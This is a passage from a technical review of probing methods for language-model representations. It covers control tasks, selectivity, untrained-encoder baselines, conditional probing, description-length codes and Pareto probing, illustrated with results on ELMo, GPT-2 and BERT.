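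A control that gives each example its own random label rules out luck, but almost any decoder would pass it. The training labels don't help with new examples, so even a decoder that memorises its entire training set scores at chance on the test set. Barez and colleagues define a control task as one that gives inputs random labels to break their link with the property, which is loose enough to include this case. They take a large gap between real and control accuracy as a sign that the representation encodes the property. With fully shuffled labels, however, the gap is just the decoder's accuracy on the real task minus chance.

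Held-out examples are enough to detect memorisation that doesn't raise the test score. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 decoders for tasks such as naming a country's capital fitted their training data almost perfectly, but 426 of them failed on the test data. The paper describes this as exactly the problem that control tasks were designed to detect, although the test data was enough to detect it. Researchers need control tasks to detect memorisation that also raises the test score.

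Such memorisation can work well on language because words recur. A decoder that has memorised "the" as a determiner gets every later "the" right without reading anything about grammar from the vector. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a task that a decoder can solve only by memorising each word's tag. For each distinct word in a corpus, they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and assigned it to every occurrence of the word, so "dog" might be tagged as a conjunction throughout. They drew the tags in proportion to their real frequencies, so each tag was about as common in the control task as in the real one.

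The model can't have learned these labels in its own training, because the labels are arbitrary. The decoder has to recognise the word from its vector and recall the tag it memorised for that word. It can therefore succeed on words it met in training and can only guess on the rest. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

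### How much decoders memorise

Hewitt and Liang took their vectors from the first layer of ELMo, a language model that reads each sentence in both directions through two recurrent layers. They trained the decoders on 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of newspaper text with grammatical annotations. Decoders with hidden layers had 1,000 units in each by default.

| Decoder for part-of-speech tags | Tagging | Control | Selectivity |
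|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| One hidden layer, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The network with one hidden layer beats the linear decoder by only a tenth of a point on tagging, and it can learn an arbitrary tag for most words. Its advantage is therefore poor evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech nonlinearly. The linear decoder also memorised a lot, partly because a few very common words make up a large share of any text.

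A high control score shows that a decoder could have memorised its answers, but not that the decoder did so on the real task. Errors on the real task gave Hewitt and Liang a hint about what their network decoder had learned. It often tagged the proper noun "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural, a mistake the linear decoder made less often. They suspected that the network detected the final "s" and the proper noun separately and combined them into a distinction of its own.

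They tried six ways of limiting the decoders. Narrowing them worked best for tagging. With ten hidden units instead of 1,000, the network lost 0.1 points on tagging and 12.2 on the control task. A linear decoder of rank 10, which compresses the vector to ten numbers before scoring the tags, also became more selective. A penalty on large weights worked at the right strength. Training on fewer sentences helped with tagging, presumably because a decoder needs less data to learn general rules than to memorise individual words.

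Dropout, which sets random parts of the decoder's input and hidden layers to zero during training, was the most popular way to limit decoders at the time, but it did not make the tagging networks more selective. Stopping training early also had little effect on tagging. Both methods are meant to narrow the gap between training and test scores, but in a control task the memorised words also occur in the test set, so a decoder can memorise them and still have a small gap.

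The results were less tidy on a harder task, in which the decoder had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. For the control, Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word one of three rules at random: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear decoder, which scores pairs of words by multiplying their vectors through a matrix, got 89.0 on the real task and 82.4 on the control, a selectivity of 6.6. The network with one hidden layer got 92.3 and 93.0, so it was better at the arbitrary task, and the network with two got 93.9 and 92.0. Dropout did help the bilinear decoder here, raising its selectivity to 16.7. (A sentence in the paper gives 16.7 as the figure without dropout, but this contradicts its table of results.)

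After tuning for selectivity, the two-layer network was still more accurate than the bilinear decoder on this task (92.8 versus 91.0). Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear decoder cannot extract some of the information about syntax in ELMo. This is plausible, but the network also scored 89.8 on the control, so some of its advantage may come from the network itself.

Another way to stop memorised words from helping is to keep the training words out of the test set, as Wallace and colleagues did with integers. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses this split to study how language models count the characters in a word, on the grounds that a word-based control doesn't suit a task that depends on spelling. The split rules out a simple lookup, but the decoder could still do the counting itself. If the vector contained a separate mark for each occurrence of a letter, a linear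 decoder could add them up.

### Untrained encoders

A random-encoder baseline keeps the real labels but replaces the trained model with one whose weights are random. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained recurrent networks on several tasks, including language modelling, translation and reproducing the input, and compared them with an untrained network. Their decoder had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. They also used an input-only baseline that predicted each word's most frequent tag in the training data.

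The table gives the tagging accuracy for the first layer of the untrained network and of a language model trained on 63 million sentences. The decoder was trained on either all of the roughly 50,000 annotated sentences, except the standard test portions, or a random sample of those training sentences.

| Decoder's training data | Untrained network | Language model | Most frequent tag per word |
|---|---|---|---|
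| 100% | 93.7 | 96.7 | 89.9 |
| 10% | 90.5 | 96.0 | 88.6 |
| 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 |

The trained model beat the untrained one by only 3 points with all the data, but by 20 points with 1% of it, when the untrained network did worse than the word counts. Zhang and Bowman found the same pattern on a harder task with 1,327 possible tags, which describe how a word can combine with its neighbours. With less data, the untrained network's score fell from 85.4 to 60.9, while the language model's fell only from 93.0 to 83.9.

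They suggested that a decoder with enough data recognises the neighbouring words from the untrained network's vectors and memorises which tags go with which combinations of words. To test this, they trained decoders to identify a word a few positions away, choosing among about 1,000 words of medium frequency. The decoders did better with vectors from the untrained networks than with those from any trained network. This supports their explanation, because it shows that the trained networks' advantage in tagging didn't come from making the neighbouring words easier to recover, but it doesn't show directly that the decoders on the untrained vectors memorised combinations.

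The word vectors below the first layer show memorisation more clearly. In the untrained network, each word's vector was a list of random numbers that identified the word. A decoder trained on the full training set in effect learned each word's most frequent tag from these vectors. It got 90.2% of the tags right, about the same as the word counts.

The amount of data can even determine whether a trained network appears better than an untrained one. The first layer of a network trained to reproduce its input scored 91.8 with all the data, which was below the untrained network, but 80.1 with 1% of the data, which was above it.

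A comparison with an untrained encoder can also miss information that the model learned. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained recurrent network and compared the result with ELMo's two trained layers. This baseline is stronger than Zhang and Bowman's because its word vectors were already trained, so it lacks only what ELMo learned from context.

| Vectors | Linear decoder: tagging | Selectivity | One hidden layer: tagging | Selectivity |
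|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

The network tags parts of speech no more accurately from ELMo's second layer than from a random encoder, but its control accuracy is lower on the second layer. Word identity is therefore harder to read from that layer, and a decoder that reaches the same tagging accuracy there presumably relies more on something else. Hewitt and Liang inferred that this was information about parts of speech that had emerged in training. They also suggested that the first layer's tagging accuracy might be slightly higher than the second's because word identity is easier to read from the first. The Stanford NLP Group is more cautious about this second inference, saying that selectivity does not confirm it and "merely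 reopens the question."

### What the vectors add to the input

Newer studies often use simple text classifiers as input-only baselines. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) trains one on the weighted word counts of each prompt, with the same cross-validation as the decoders on hidden vectors. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses counts of strings of three to five characters. If such a classifier matched the decoder, the labels could simply reflect the wording of the text. If it did worse, this would show only that the vectors are more useful than counts. The text could still determine the label through word order, for example, and a classifier using counts would then fail to predict it.

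*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* also multiplies the hidden vectors by a random matrix that reduces them to 64 numbers, to measure how much information about the label survives the compression. The trained model still computes the vectors, so this is not a random encoder.

Subtracting a baseline's score from the decoder's score can be misleading when the two rely on different information. Suppose a label has two parts, each a fair coin flip, and the word determines one part while the context determines the other. If the word vector $B$ encodes only the word's part and the model's vector $R$ encodes only the context's part, each gives 1 of the label's 2 bits. The difference between their scores is zero, even though $R$ provides a bit that $B$ lacks.

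Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline to both decoders. One decoder gets $B$ and $R$ joined into a single long vector, and the other gets $B$ joined to a vector of zeros, which only fills the space. Conditional probing performance is

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;R]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;0]).$$

In the example, the first decoder can obtain 2 bits and the second 1, so the model's vector gets credit for the 1 bit that the word lacked. If performance is the negative log loss, the difference estimates conditional usable information,

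$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to Y\mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,R),$$

where $H_{\mathcal V}$ is the lowest average loss that the family of decoders can reach. Hewitt and colleagues used linear decoders.

They applied this to the disagreement between ELMo's layers, with word vectors as the baseline. On coarse part-of-speech tags, plain subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. The first layer's lead halved once the decoder no longer had to recover the word from the model's vector. For labels of grammatical relations, the lead shrank from 0.18 to 0.13 bits. The earlier suspicion about word identity was therefore partly right.

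In RoBERTa, a later model with twelve layers, plain subtraction made part-of-speech information seem to fade in the deeper layers. Conditional probing showed that what faded was mostly information the word vector already supplied, while information from context lasted into much deeper layers. Switching methods did not change the results for sentiment or for the names of people and places.

Conditional probing still depends on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is only the word itself, a model's vector gets credit for encoding the neighbouring words, even if the decoder infers the tag from them. Zhang and Bowman's untrained network encoded neighbouring words very well, so it could also beat this baseline. To measure what training contributed, a researcher would have to run the conditional comparison on an untrained encoder as well. Linear decoders reduce the problem because they can't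 freely combine a word with its neighbours.

### An objection from prompting

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a case in which control tasks and random encoders led to opposite conclusions. They replaced the separate decoder with a prompt made of trainable vectors, called a prefix, that goes before the sentence. The frozen language model then predicts a label as its next token, and training changes only the prefix. They compared this method with two ordinary decoders, on GPT-2 small and on a copy with random weights.

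| Method | Trained GPT-2: tagging | Trained: control | Random GPT-2: tagging | Random: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Multilayer network | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Prompting had the lowest selectivity of the three on the trained model, at 19.8 points. On the random model, its accuracy was barely above the 12.6% from always choosing the most common tag. Li and colleagues took this low accuracy as a sign that prompting learns very little of the task by itself.

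They resolved the conflict by rejecting an assumption they saw behind control tasks, that control accuracy is due to the decoder alone. Control accuracy fell with all three methods when the model was random, and for prompting it fell from 74.5 to 7.7. If only the decoder mattered, it should have learned the random labels equally well from any vectors, so control accuracy must also depend on the representation.

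The objection is correct that control accuracy depends on the representation, and Hewitt and Liang's own results support it. Their linear decoder scored 71.2 on the control with ELMo's first layer, 65.2 with the second and 75.7 with the untrained network. Randomising the model raised control accuracy in their experiment but lowered it in GPT-2. They had also stated that the decoder must first identify the word from its vector, so their definition already allowed for this dependence. The objection mainly counts against treating control accuracy as a measure of the decoder's capacity alone.

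It is less successful as a defence of prompting. A prefix influences every layer of the model, so the trained model performs part of the decoding, and randomising it damages both the decoder and the representation. With the trained model, the prefix scored 74.5% on a made-up assignment of tags that GPT-2 can't have learned in pretraining, which is direct evidence that prompting can learn a task. Li and colleagues acknowledged that their method still has trainable parameters, and suggested that noise in a random model may prevent the prefix from learning.

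Selectivity is still useful for comparing decoders on the same vectors, since differences in control accuracy then come from the decoders and how they were trained. It can also indicate that word identity is easier to read from one layer than from another. It doesn't work well as a fixed threshold for judging decoders across studies. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) reported a selectivity of 33 for a two-layer network on RoBERTa, with 96% on tagging and 63% on the control, and considered this in line with accepted work. That is far above the 4.5 of Hewitt and Liang's default network, but the tag set had 17 labels instead of 45, and the model and corpus were different. Starace and colleagues also stopped training on the control after as many updates as the real task had needed, which would make a decoder that memorises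 slowly look selective.

High selectivity doesn't rule out a decoder that computes the answer itself by a general rule. A decoder that read 17 and 25 from a vector and had learned to add them would do well on real sums and badly on random labels, so it would be highly selective. Detecting it would require control labels that follow a different rule that is just as easy to learn, as in the counterfactual-world baselines used on models with known hidden variables.

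### Controls for position

Randomising labels by word often doesn't suit current experiments, because the labels belong to steps in a longer process. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trains decoders to report a running state, such as parity (whether the number of ones so far is odd or even). In its control, each sequence gets the complete series of labels from another sequence. This keeps the frequency of each state at each position but breaks the link to the sequence's content. On all three tasks, control accuracy stayed within 0.003 of the best possible from position alone. For parity, that best was 0.5, while the real decoders reached at least 0.9997, so position can't explain their success.

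Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, faced the same problem with written reasoning. They let a model reason step by step and recorded its hidden vector at every token. They then ran the model on the same question with an instruction to answer directly, and replaced the last vector of that prompt with one from the reasoning. They labelled the inserted vector "recovering" if the model then gave the correct answer and "failed" if it didn't. For each of 25 tasks, they trained a linear decoder to predict this label from the vector and tested it only on questions it hadn't seen.

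Earlier positions in the reasoning tend to recover the answer more often than later ones, so a decoder could do well by working out a vector's position and predicting the usual result there. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls to measure this. The origin control gives all vectors at a position the same random label, as Hewitt and Liang gave all occurrences of a word the same tag. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the vectors at each position, so each position keeps its true success rate but the labels no longer match the questions. They scored all decoders by AUROC, where random guessing gives 0.5.

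| Average over 25 tasks | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC with real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| AUROC, origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| AUROC, within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity, origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity, within-position control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The origin control shows that the decoders could memorise arbitrary labels for positions to some extent. The positions' real success rates helped them less: the within-position control scored only slightly above guessing, so most of the decoders' success came from differences between vectors at the same position. The weakest case was a task about causal judgements on Qwen, where the real decoder scored 0.524, with selectivities of −0.021 against the origin control and 0.042 against the within-position control. These results are too weak to support a claim that the label was readable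 there.

The decoders also worked to some extent on tasks they had not been trained on. They averaged 0.663 on LLaMA and 0.630 on Qwen over all pairs of different tasks, while the within-position controls averaged 0.518 and 0.507. A shortcut specific to one task's questions could not explain this transfer between tasks.

Neither control tests whether the decoder recognises easy questions. If most vectors from an easy question recover its answer, a decoder that detects easy questions will beat both controls without distinguishing good vectors from bad ones in the same chain. The decoder might also recognise the current token, for example a number that has just completed the solution. Mehrafarin and Konstas could test whether it detects easy questions by scoring each question's vectors separately, and whether it recognises tokens by adding a baseline that receives only the current token and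 its position.

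## Measuring how much data and capacity the decoder needs

A trained model's advantage can be hard to see until the researcher restricts the decoder, as Zhang and Bowman did by cutting its training data and Hewitt and Liang did by reducing its width. But the size of the advantage depends on the restriction, and there is no obvious reason to choose one amount of data or one width over another. Later work therefore measures how much data or capacity a decoder needs to reach its accuracy.

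### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine accuracy and cost in a single number. Imagine that Alice has a model's vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and their labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, while Bob has only the vectors. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both had the same trained decoder $p$, she could use short codes for the labels it considers probable, and her message would take

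$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(y_i\mid x_i)$$

bits, which is the decoder's total log loss. A decoder that had memorised the labels would make this message very short. But Bob doesn't have the decoder, so the description length also has to include the cost of getting it to him. Without any decoder, $n$ labels of $K$ equally likely kinds take $n\log_2 K$ bits, which is called the uniform code.

In the variational code, Alice sends the decoder's weights and then the labels. Sending every weight at full precision would be wasteful, so she describes a distribution $\beta$ over the weights, relative to a prior distribution $\alpha$ that she and Bob agreed on beforehand. The expected length is

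$$L^{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\big[\ell(\theta)\big],$$

where $\ell(\theta)$ is the total log loss, in bits, of a decoder with weights $\theta$. The first term is the cost of the decoder. A weight that can vary without harming the predictions can stay close to the prior and costs almost nothing. Voita and Titov chose a prior that removes unneeded units during training, so the method also reveals how large a network the task required.

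In the online code, Alice never sends any weights. She and Bob agree on the decoder's architecture, its random seed and the training procedure. She sends the first $t_1$ labels with the uniform code, and both of them train the same decoder on those labels. She uses it to encode the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on until $t_S = n$:

$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j\mid x_j),$$

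where $\theta_i$ are the weights after training on the first $t_i$ labels. If the decoder learns from few examples, most of the labels are cheap to send. The online code is easier to implement than the variational code because it only requires training an ordinary decoder several times.

### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose there are 1,600 labels of four kinds, so the uniform code takes 2 bits per label. Decoders for representations A and B both reach 98% accuracy and a loss of 0.2 bits per label on new examples, but A's decoder needs 400 training examples to do so and B's needs 800.

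| Labels sent | Training examples so far | A: bits per label | A: total | B: bits per label | B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.6 | 60 | 1.8 | 180 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.3 | 60 | 1.4 | 280 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.2 | 80 | 0.8 | 320 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 0.2 | 160 | 0.2 | 160 |
| All | | | 560 | | 1,140 |

Final accuracy does not distinguish the two representations, but B's code is twice as long. If Bob had started with the finished decoder, sending all 1,600 labels would have taken 320 bits with either representation. The remaining 240 bits for A and 820 bits for B were needed because the decoder had to be learned. One would expect a difference like this if A held the sum of two numbers and B held only the numbers, so that the decoder had to learn to add.

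### Code lengths for ELMo

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment on ELMo, with the same corpus, tags and control task. Their main decoder had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives the code lengths, in thousands of bits, for about 950,000 training words.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: tags | Accuracy: control | Variational: tags | Variational: control | Online: tags | Online: control |
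|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, where a word has the same vector in every sentence, the decoder was more accurate on the arbitrary labels than on the real tags, but the arbitrary labels took 1.6 to 1.7 times as many bits to encode. The accuracy result reflects the fact that the word alone determines the arbitrary label but not always the real tag, although Voita and Titov count the result as simply wrong. The shorter code for the real tags shows that they are easier to learn, presumably because words with similar vectors often share a tag.

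The pruned decoders support this explanation. At layer 1, the variational method kept 55 and 35 of the 1,000 units in the two hidden layers for real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the control labels.

They then tried ten decoders, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, eight of these were more accurate on the control task and the two narrowest were more accurate on the real one, but the control code was longer for all ten. The code lengths for real tags barely changed, with the variational code at layer 1 staying between 82 and 85 kilobits. The control codes varied more. At layer 1, the online code ranged from 477 to 790 kilobits and was longest for narrow decoders, which are bad at memorising. So the control code was reliably longer, but how much longer depended on the decoder.

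Accuracy on the real tags was also fairly stable, and it was higher for layer 1 than for layer 2 with all ten decoders. But changing the random seed could reverse that order. One seed gave 97.48 for layer 1 and 97.31 for layer 2, and another gave 97.38 and 97.48. The code lengths of the two layers stayed well apart across five seeds.

### Learning curves and the size of the dataset

*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) relates these measures to a single curve. Let $L(n)$ be the expected loss on new examples of a decoder trained on $n$ examples. An ordinary probing score corresponds to one point on this curve. Estimates of mutual information are meant to measure its limit as $n$ grows. Description length is roughly the area under the curve from 0 to the size of the dataset, so it depends on how many labeled examples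 the researcher has.

They show that this can change which representation looks better, using an example where each label is the parity of a secret subset of $d$ bits. One representation is the label, randomly flipped some of the time, and the other is the raw bits. A decoder quickly learns to copy the noisy label but can never correct its errors. With the raw bits it does badly at first, but once it has $d$ linearly independent examples, it can find the subset exactly by solving equations. The description length is therefore shorter with the noisy label on small datasets and with the raw bits on large ones.

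The same reversal occurred on ELMo. Layer 0 had a shorter code than layer 1 with 461 tagging examples (885 versus 1,009), but a much longer one with 474,838 examples (about 92,400 versus 52,600).

Whitney and colleagues propose choosing a target loss $\varepsilon$ in advance and adding up only the loss above it:

$$\text{surplus description length} = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\max\big(0,\;L(i)-\varepsilon\big).$$

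In the invented example with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ bits, the surplus is 240 bits for A and 820 for B, and it stays the same however many more labels Alice sends. The full description length keeps growing by 0.2 bits per label for both, so the ratio of B's length to A's would shrink towards 1. A simpler measure is the number of examples needed to reach $\varepsilon$. For ELMo with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, layer 1 needed about 238,000 examples, layer 2 needed the full 474,838, and layer 0 did not reach the target.

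The researcher still has to choose $\varepsilon$, and the choice can determine the result. In the parity example, a lenient target favours the noisy label and a strict one favours the raw bits. But choosing $\varepsilon$ makes the standard for success explicit, which is better than letting the result depend on how much data happened to be available.

The length of the online code also depends on where the blocks end. Voita and Titov sent only 0.1% of the labels with the uniform code. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025), which still uses this kind of decoder, first trains it on 10% of the data. If the first 10% of the labels are sent with the uniform code, no representation can compress the labels more than tenfold. The variational code for ELMo's first layer compressed them sixtyfold. Compression figures from studies with different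 block schedules are therefore not comparable.

### Reporting the whole curve

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, propose training many decoders and plotting accuracy against complexity. A decoder is Pareto optimal if no other decoder is both simpler and more accurate, and these decoders form a frontier. The area under the frontier, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarises a representation in one number, although they recommend publishing the curve as well. The proposal departs from Pimentel's earlier argument, made with other colleagues, that one should always use the best-performing decoder.

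They explain why neither accuracy nor simplicity is enough alone. Maximising accuracy leads back to the problem with mutual information, since the accuracy of the best possible decoder measures what the sentence determines. If only simple decoders count, the best representation is often a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 that identifies the word. A very simple decoder can use little besides the word's identity, which a one-hot vector provides in the most convenient form.

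For linear decoders, they measured complexity by the rank of the weight matrix or by its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. For networks with up to five hidden layers, they trained the same architecture on shuffled labels and recorded how many labels it could memorise. Unlike Hewitt and Liang, they shuffled labels separately for each occurrence of a word and measured accuracy on the training set, because they wanted to measure how much the decoder could memorise.

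The choice of complexity measure can reverse a comparison between representations. For part-of-speech tags in Finnish, fastText's fixed word vectors had a larger hypervolume than BERT's contextual ones under the nuclear norm (0.90 versus 0.86) but a smaller one under rank (0.78 versus 0.80). A curve gives more information than a single score, but researchers still have to choose how to measure a decoder's simplicity.

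Pimentel and colleagues similarly object that description length depends on the prior. A researcher could choose a prior that gives an intuitively complicated decoder a short description length. The objection applies directly to the variational code. The online code has no explicit prior, but the architecture and training procedure have a similar effect because they determine what the decoder learns quickly.

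In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) select the best decoder for each representation, so the results depend less on any one decoder. They score a decoder by its Bayesian evidence, the probability it assigns to all the correct labels when averaged over weights drawn from the prior. The negative logarithm of the evidence is a description length, and the length of the variational code is an upper bound on it. The evidence is low if the decoder is too simple to assign the labels much probability under any weights, or so flexible that it spreads its probability over many possible labellings.

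On tasks about words and grammatical relations, the best decoder usually had at least one hidden layer, which is a reason not to use linear decoders by default. Linear decoders could also overfit when the penalty on their weights was too weak. Random vectors never beat pretrained ones in these experiments. However, Immer and colleagues drew a new random vector for every example, so those vectors held no information. An untrained network would have been a harder baseline because it still encodes the words in the sentence.

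### Selecting decoders with controls

A researcher who wants to report a single decoder needs a rule for choosing it. Hewitt and Liang used selectivity, which compares a decoder's performance on real labels with its performance on control labels for the same vectors. Pimentel and colleagues, in their information-theoretic paper, proposed keeping the labels and randomising the vectors instead, with a control function. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) argue in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* that the two rules are nearly equivalent if both use log loss.

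Zhu and Rudzicz decompose a decoder's log loss into $H(Y) - I(Y;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, where $p$ denotes the true probabilities and $q$ the decoder's. The loss can be low because the vector has high mutual information with the label or because the decoder fits the true distribution closely. They equate the first with the representation being informative and the second with the decoder learning the task, and conclude that Hewitt and Liang's distinction between the two is valid. But a vector that holds only 17 and 25 determines their sum. If the decoder has learned to add, the mutual information is high and the KL term is low, even though the model never did the addition.

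Each rule subtracts the real loss from a control loss. If the control is perfectly random, the difference equals $I(Y;R)$ minus an error of the form

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) - \mathrm{KL}(p_c\,\|\,q_c) + \text{constant},$$

where $c$ marks the control. The errors of the two rules then differ only by terms that depend on the randomisation and the distribution of labels. This requires the control labels to be independent of the vectors. Hewitt and Liang's labels are not, because each word keeps its label and the vector reveals the word. The proof therefore applies to an idealised version of their rule.

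Zhu and Rudzicz also ranked more than 10,000 decoder configurations on a multilingual version of BERT. The rank correlation between selectivity, measured in accuracy, and the control-function rule, measured in loss, was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They call this high agreement because accuracy and loss versions of the same rule correlated about as weakly, at 0.06 to 0.18. Correlations this close to zero are poor evidence of agreement, and they did not report the most relevant comparison, which is between the two rules when both are measured in log loss. Their plots are better evidence. Under both rules, decoders with a small penalty on weights ranked higher, and decoders with one narrow hidden layer often ranked above linear ones. Belinkov's summary that the rules are almost equivalent "both theoretically and empirically" overstates the empirical evidence.

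### Widening the decoder step by step

When a larger decoder does better than a small one, part of the difference may come from how well each was trained. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, avoid much of this problem by using a series of decoders of increasing capacity. They study convolutional image networks rather than language models, and measure how much of a layer's input a decoder can reconstruct from the layer's output. Their main score is $R^2$, the share of the input's variance that the reconstruction explains on held-out images.

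The first decoder is linear. A least-squares formula gives its best weights exactly, so there is no training procedure to tune. Each larger decoder adds a small nonlinear network whose hidden layer is 1, 4 or 16 times as wide as the layer's output. The added network's output weights start at zero, so each larger decoder begins as the linear solution, and any improvement comes from the extra capacity.

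Spiridonov and colleagues set two standards before running this check on five networks. At least 80% of the cases should gain less than 0.01 in $R^2$ when the decoder widens from 4 to 16 times, and at least 90% should score below 0.1 when the decoder is trained on shuffled targets. Only 63% met the first standard, and only 58% met the second. Most of the failures were in layers that compress their input, where wider decoders kept recovering more, so the researchers treat the scores for those layers as lower bounds.

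Comparisons between pretrained and random weights were more robust. The difference had the same sign with the linear decoder and the widest one in 18 of 20 cases, and the median change in its size was 0.010. They therefore regard effects below about 0.01 as too small to separate from the effect of decoder choice. By that standard, their average differences for ResNet18, ResNet50, MobileNetV2 and SqueezeNet, all between −0.006 and +0.006, are too small to show much about what training did.

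### Cheap labels and easy tasks

If a decoder needs little data and few units to predict a label, the representation probably holds the label in an explicit form. There is some evidence that ease of extraction also affects the model's own predictions. Belinkov reports that Lovering and colleagues (2021) found a correlation between how easily a decoder could extract a property, measured by description length, and how often the model's predictions were consistent with that property. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) also uses description length to measure how easily two biases can be extracted from a model's vectors.

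A decoder can also need little data or capacity because the task is easy. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues tagged words by looking up each one's most common tag in the training data, and got 72 to 87% right across five languages. They concluded that tagging is too easy to show what contextual vectors add, and switched to parsing, where the decoder has to identify which other word each word in the sentence depends on. The table gives hypervolumes with memorisation as the measure of complexity.

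| Task | Vectors | Basque | English | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | BERT | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Tagging | fastText | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Parsing | BERT | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Parsing | fastText | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

BERT clearly beats the baselines on parsing except in Marathi. But none of those baselines used context, so an untrained network that merely mixed in the neighbouring words might also have beaten them. Voita and Titov compared ELMo with an untrained version that kept its trained word vectors but replaced everything above them with random matrices. The table shows how many kilobits are needed to encode the labels using layer 0 and using the first layer of each network. The last column gives the untrained network's reduction from layer 0 as a share of the trained network's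 reduction.

| Task | Code | Layer 0 | Untrained | Trained | Share of saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tags | Variational | 483 | 273 | 209 | 77% |
| Part-of-speech tags | Online | 462 | 294 | 192 | 62% |
| Grammatical relations | Variational | 158 | 103 | 80 | 71% |
| Grammatical relations | Online | 175 | 106 | 74 | 68% |
| Types of phrase | Variational | 1,181 | 877 | 603 | 53% |
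| Types of phrase | Online | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 | 12% |

For tags and grammatical relations, most of the saving came from having the context available, and less than 40% depended on training the network. The results for phrases also weaken Voita and Titov's claim that the variational and online codes agree. Both codes are shorter for the trained network, but they give very different estimates of how much an untrained one achieves. On coreference (deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing), even the order differed at layer 2. The variational code was slightly longer for the trained network than for the untrained one, at 56.8 versus 54.3 kilobits, while the online code was shorter, at 55 versus 65.

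## Decoders whose labels do not name the property sought

Cutting a decoder's training data or width makes it harder for the decoder to learn the task by itself. A stricter approach is to withhold the labels for the property sought. If a decoder groups people's names together without being trained on labels that identify them, the grouping probably comes from the vectors. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, developed this idea into a method called latent subclass learning. Their decoder answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a phrase is a named entity (a person, place, date and so on), and sorts its "yes" answers into classes for which it has no labels.

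### Summing over hidden classes

An ordinary yes-or-no decoder computes one score from the vector $h$ and turns it into a probability, $P(\text{yes}\mid h) = \sigma(w\cdot h)$. Latent subclass learning computes $N$ scores, $s_i = w_i\cdot h$, one for each hidden class, and fixes the score for "no" at zero. Softmax turns these $N+1$ scores into probabilities. Since the labels only distinguish yes from no, the decoder adds up the probabilities of all the hidden classes:

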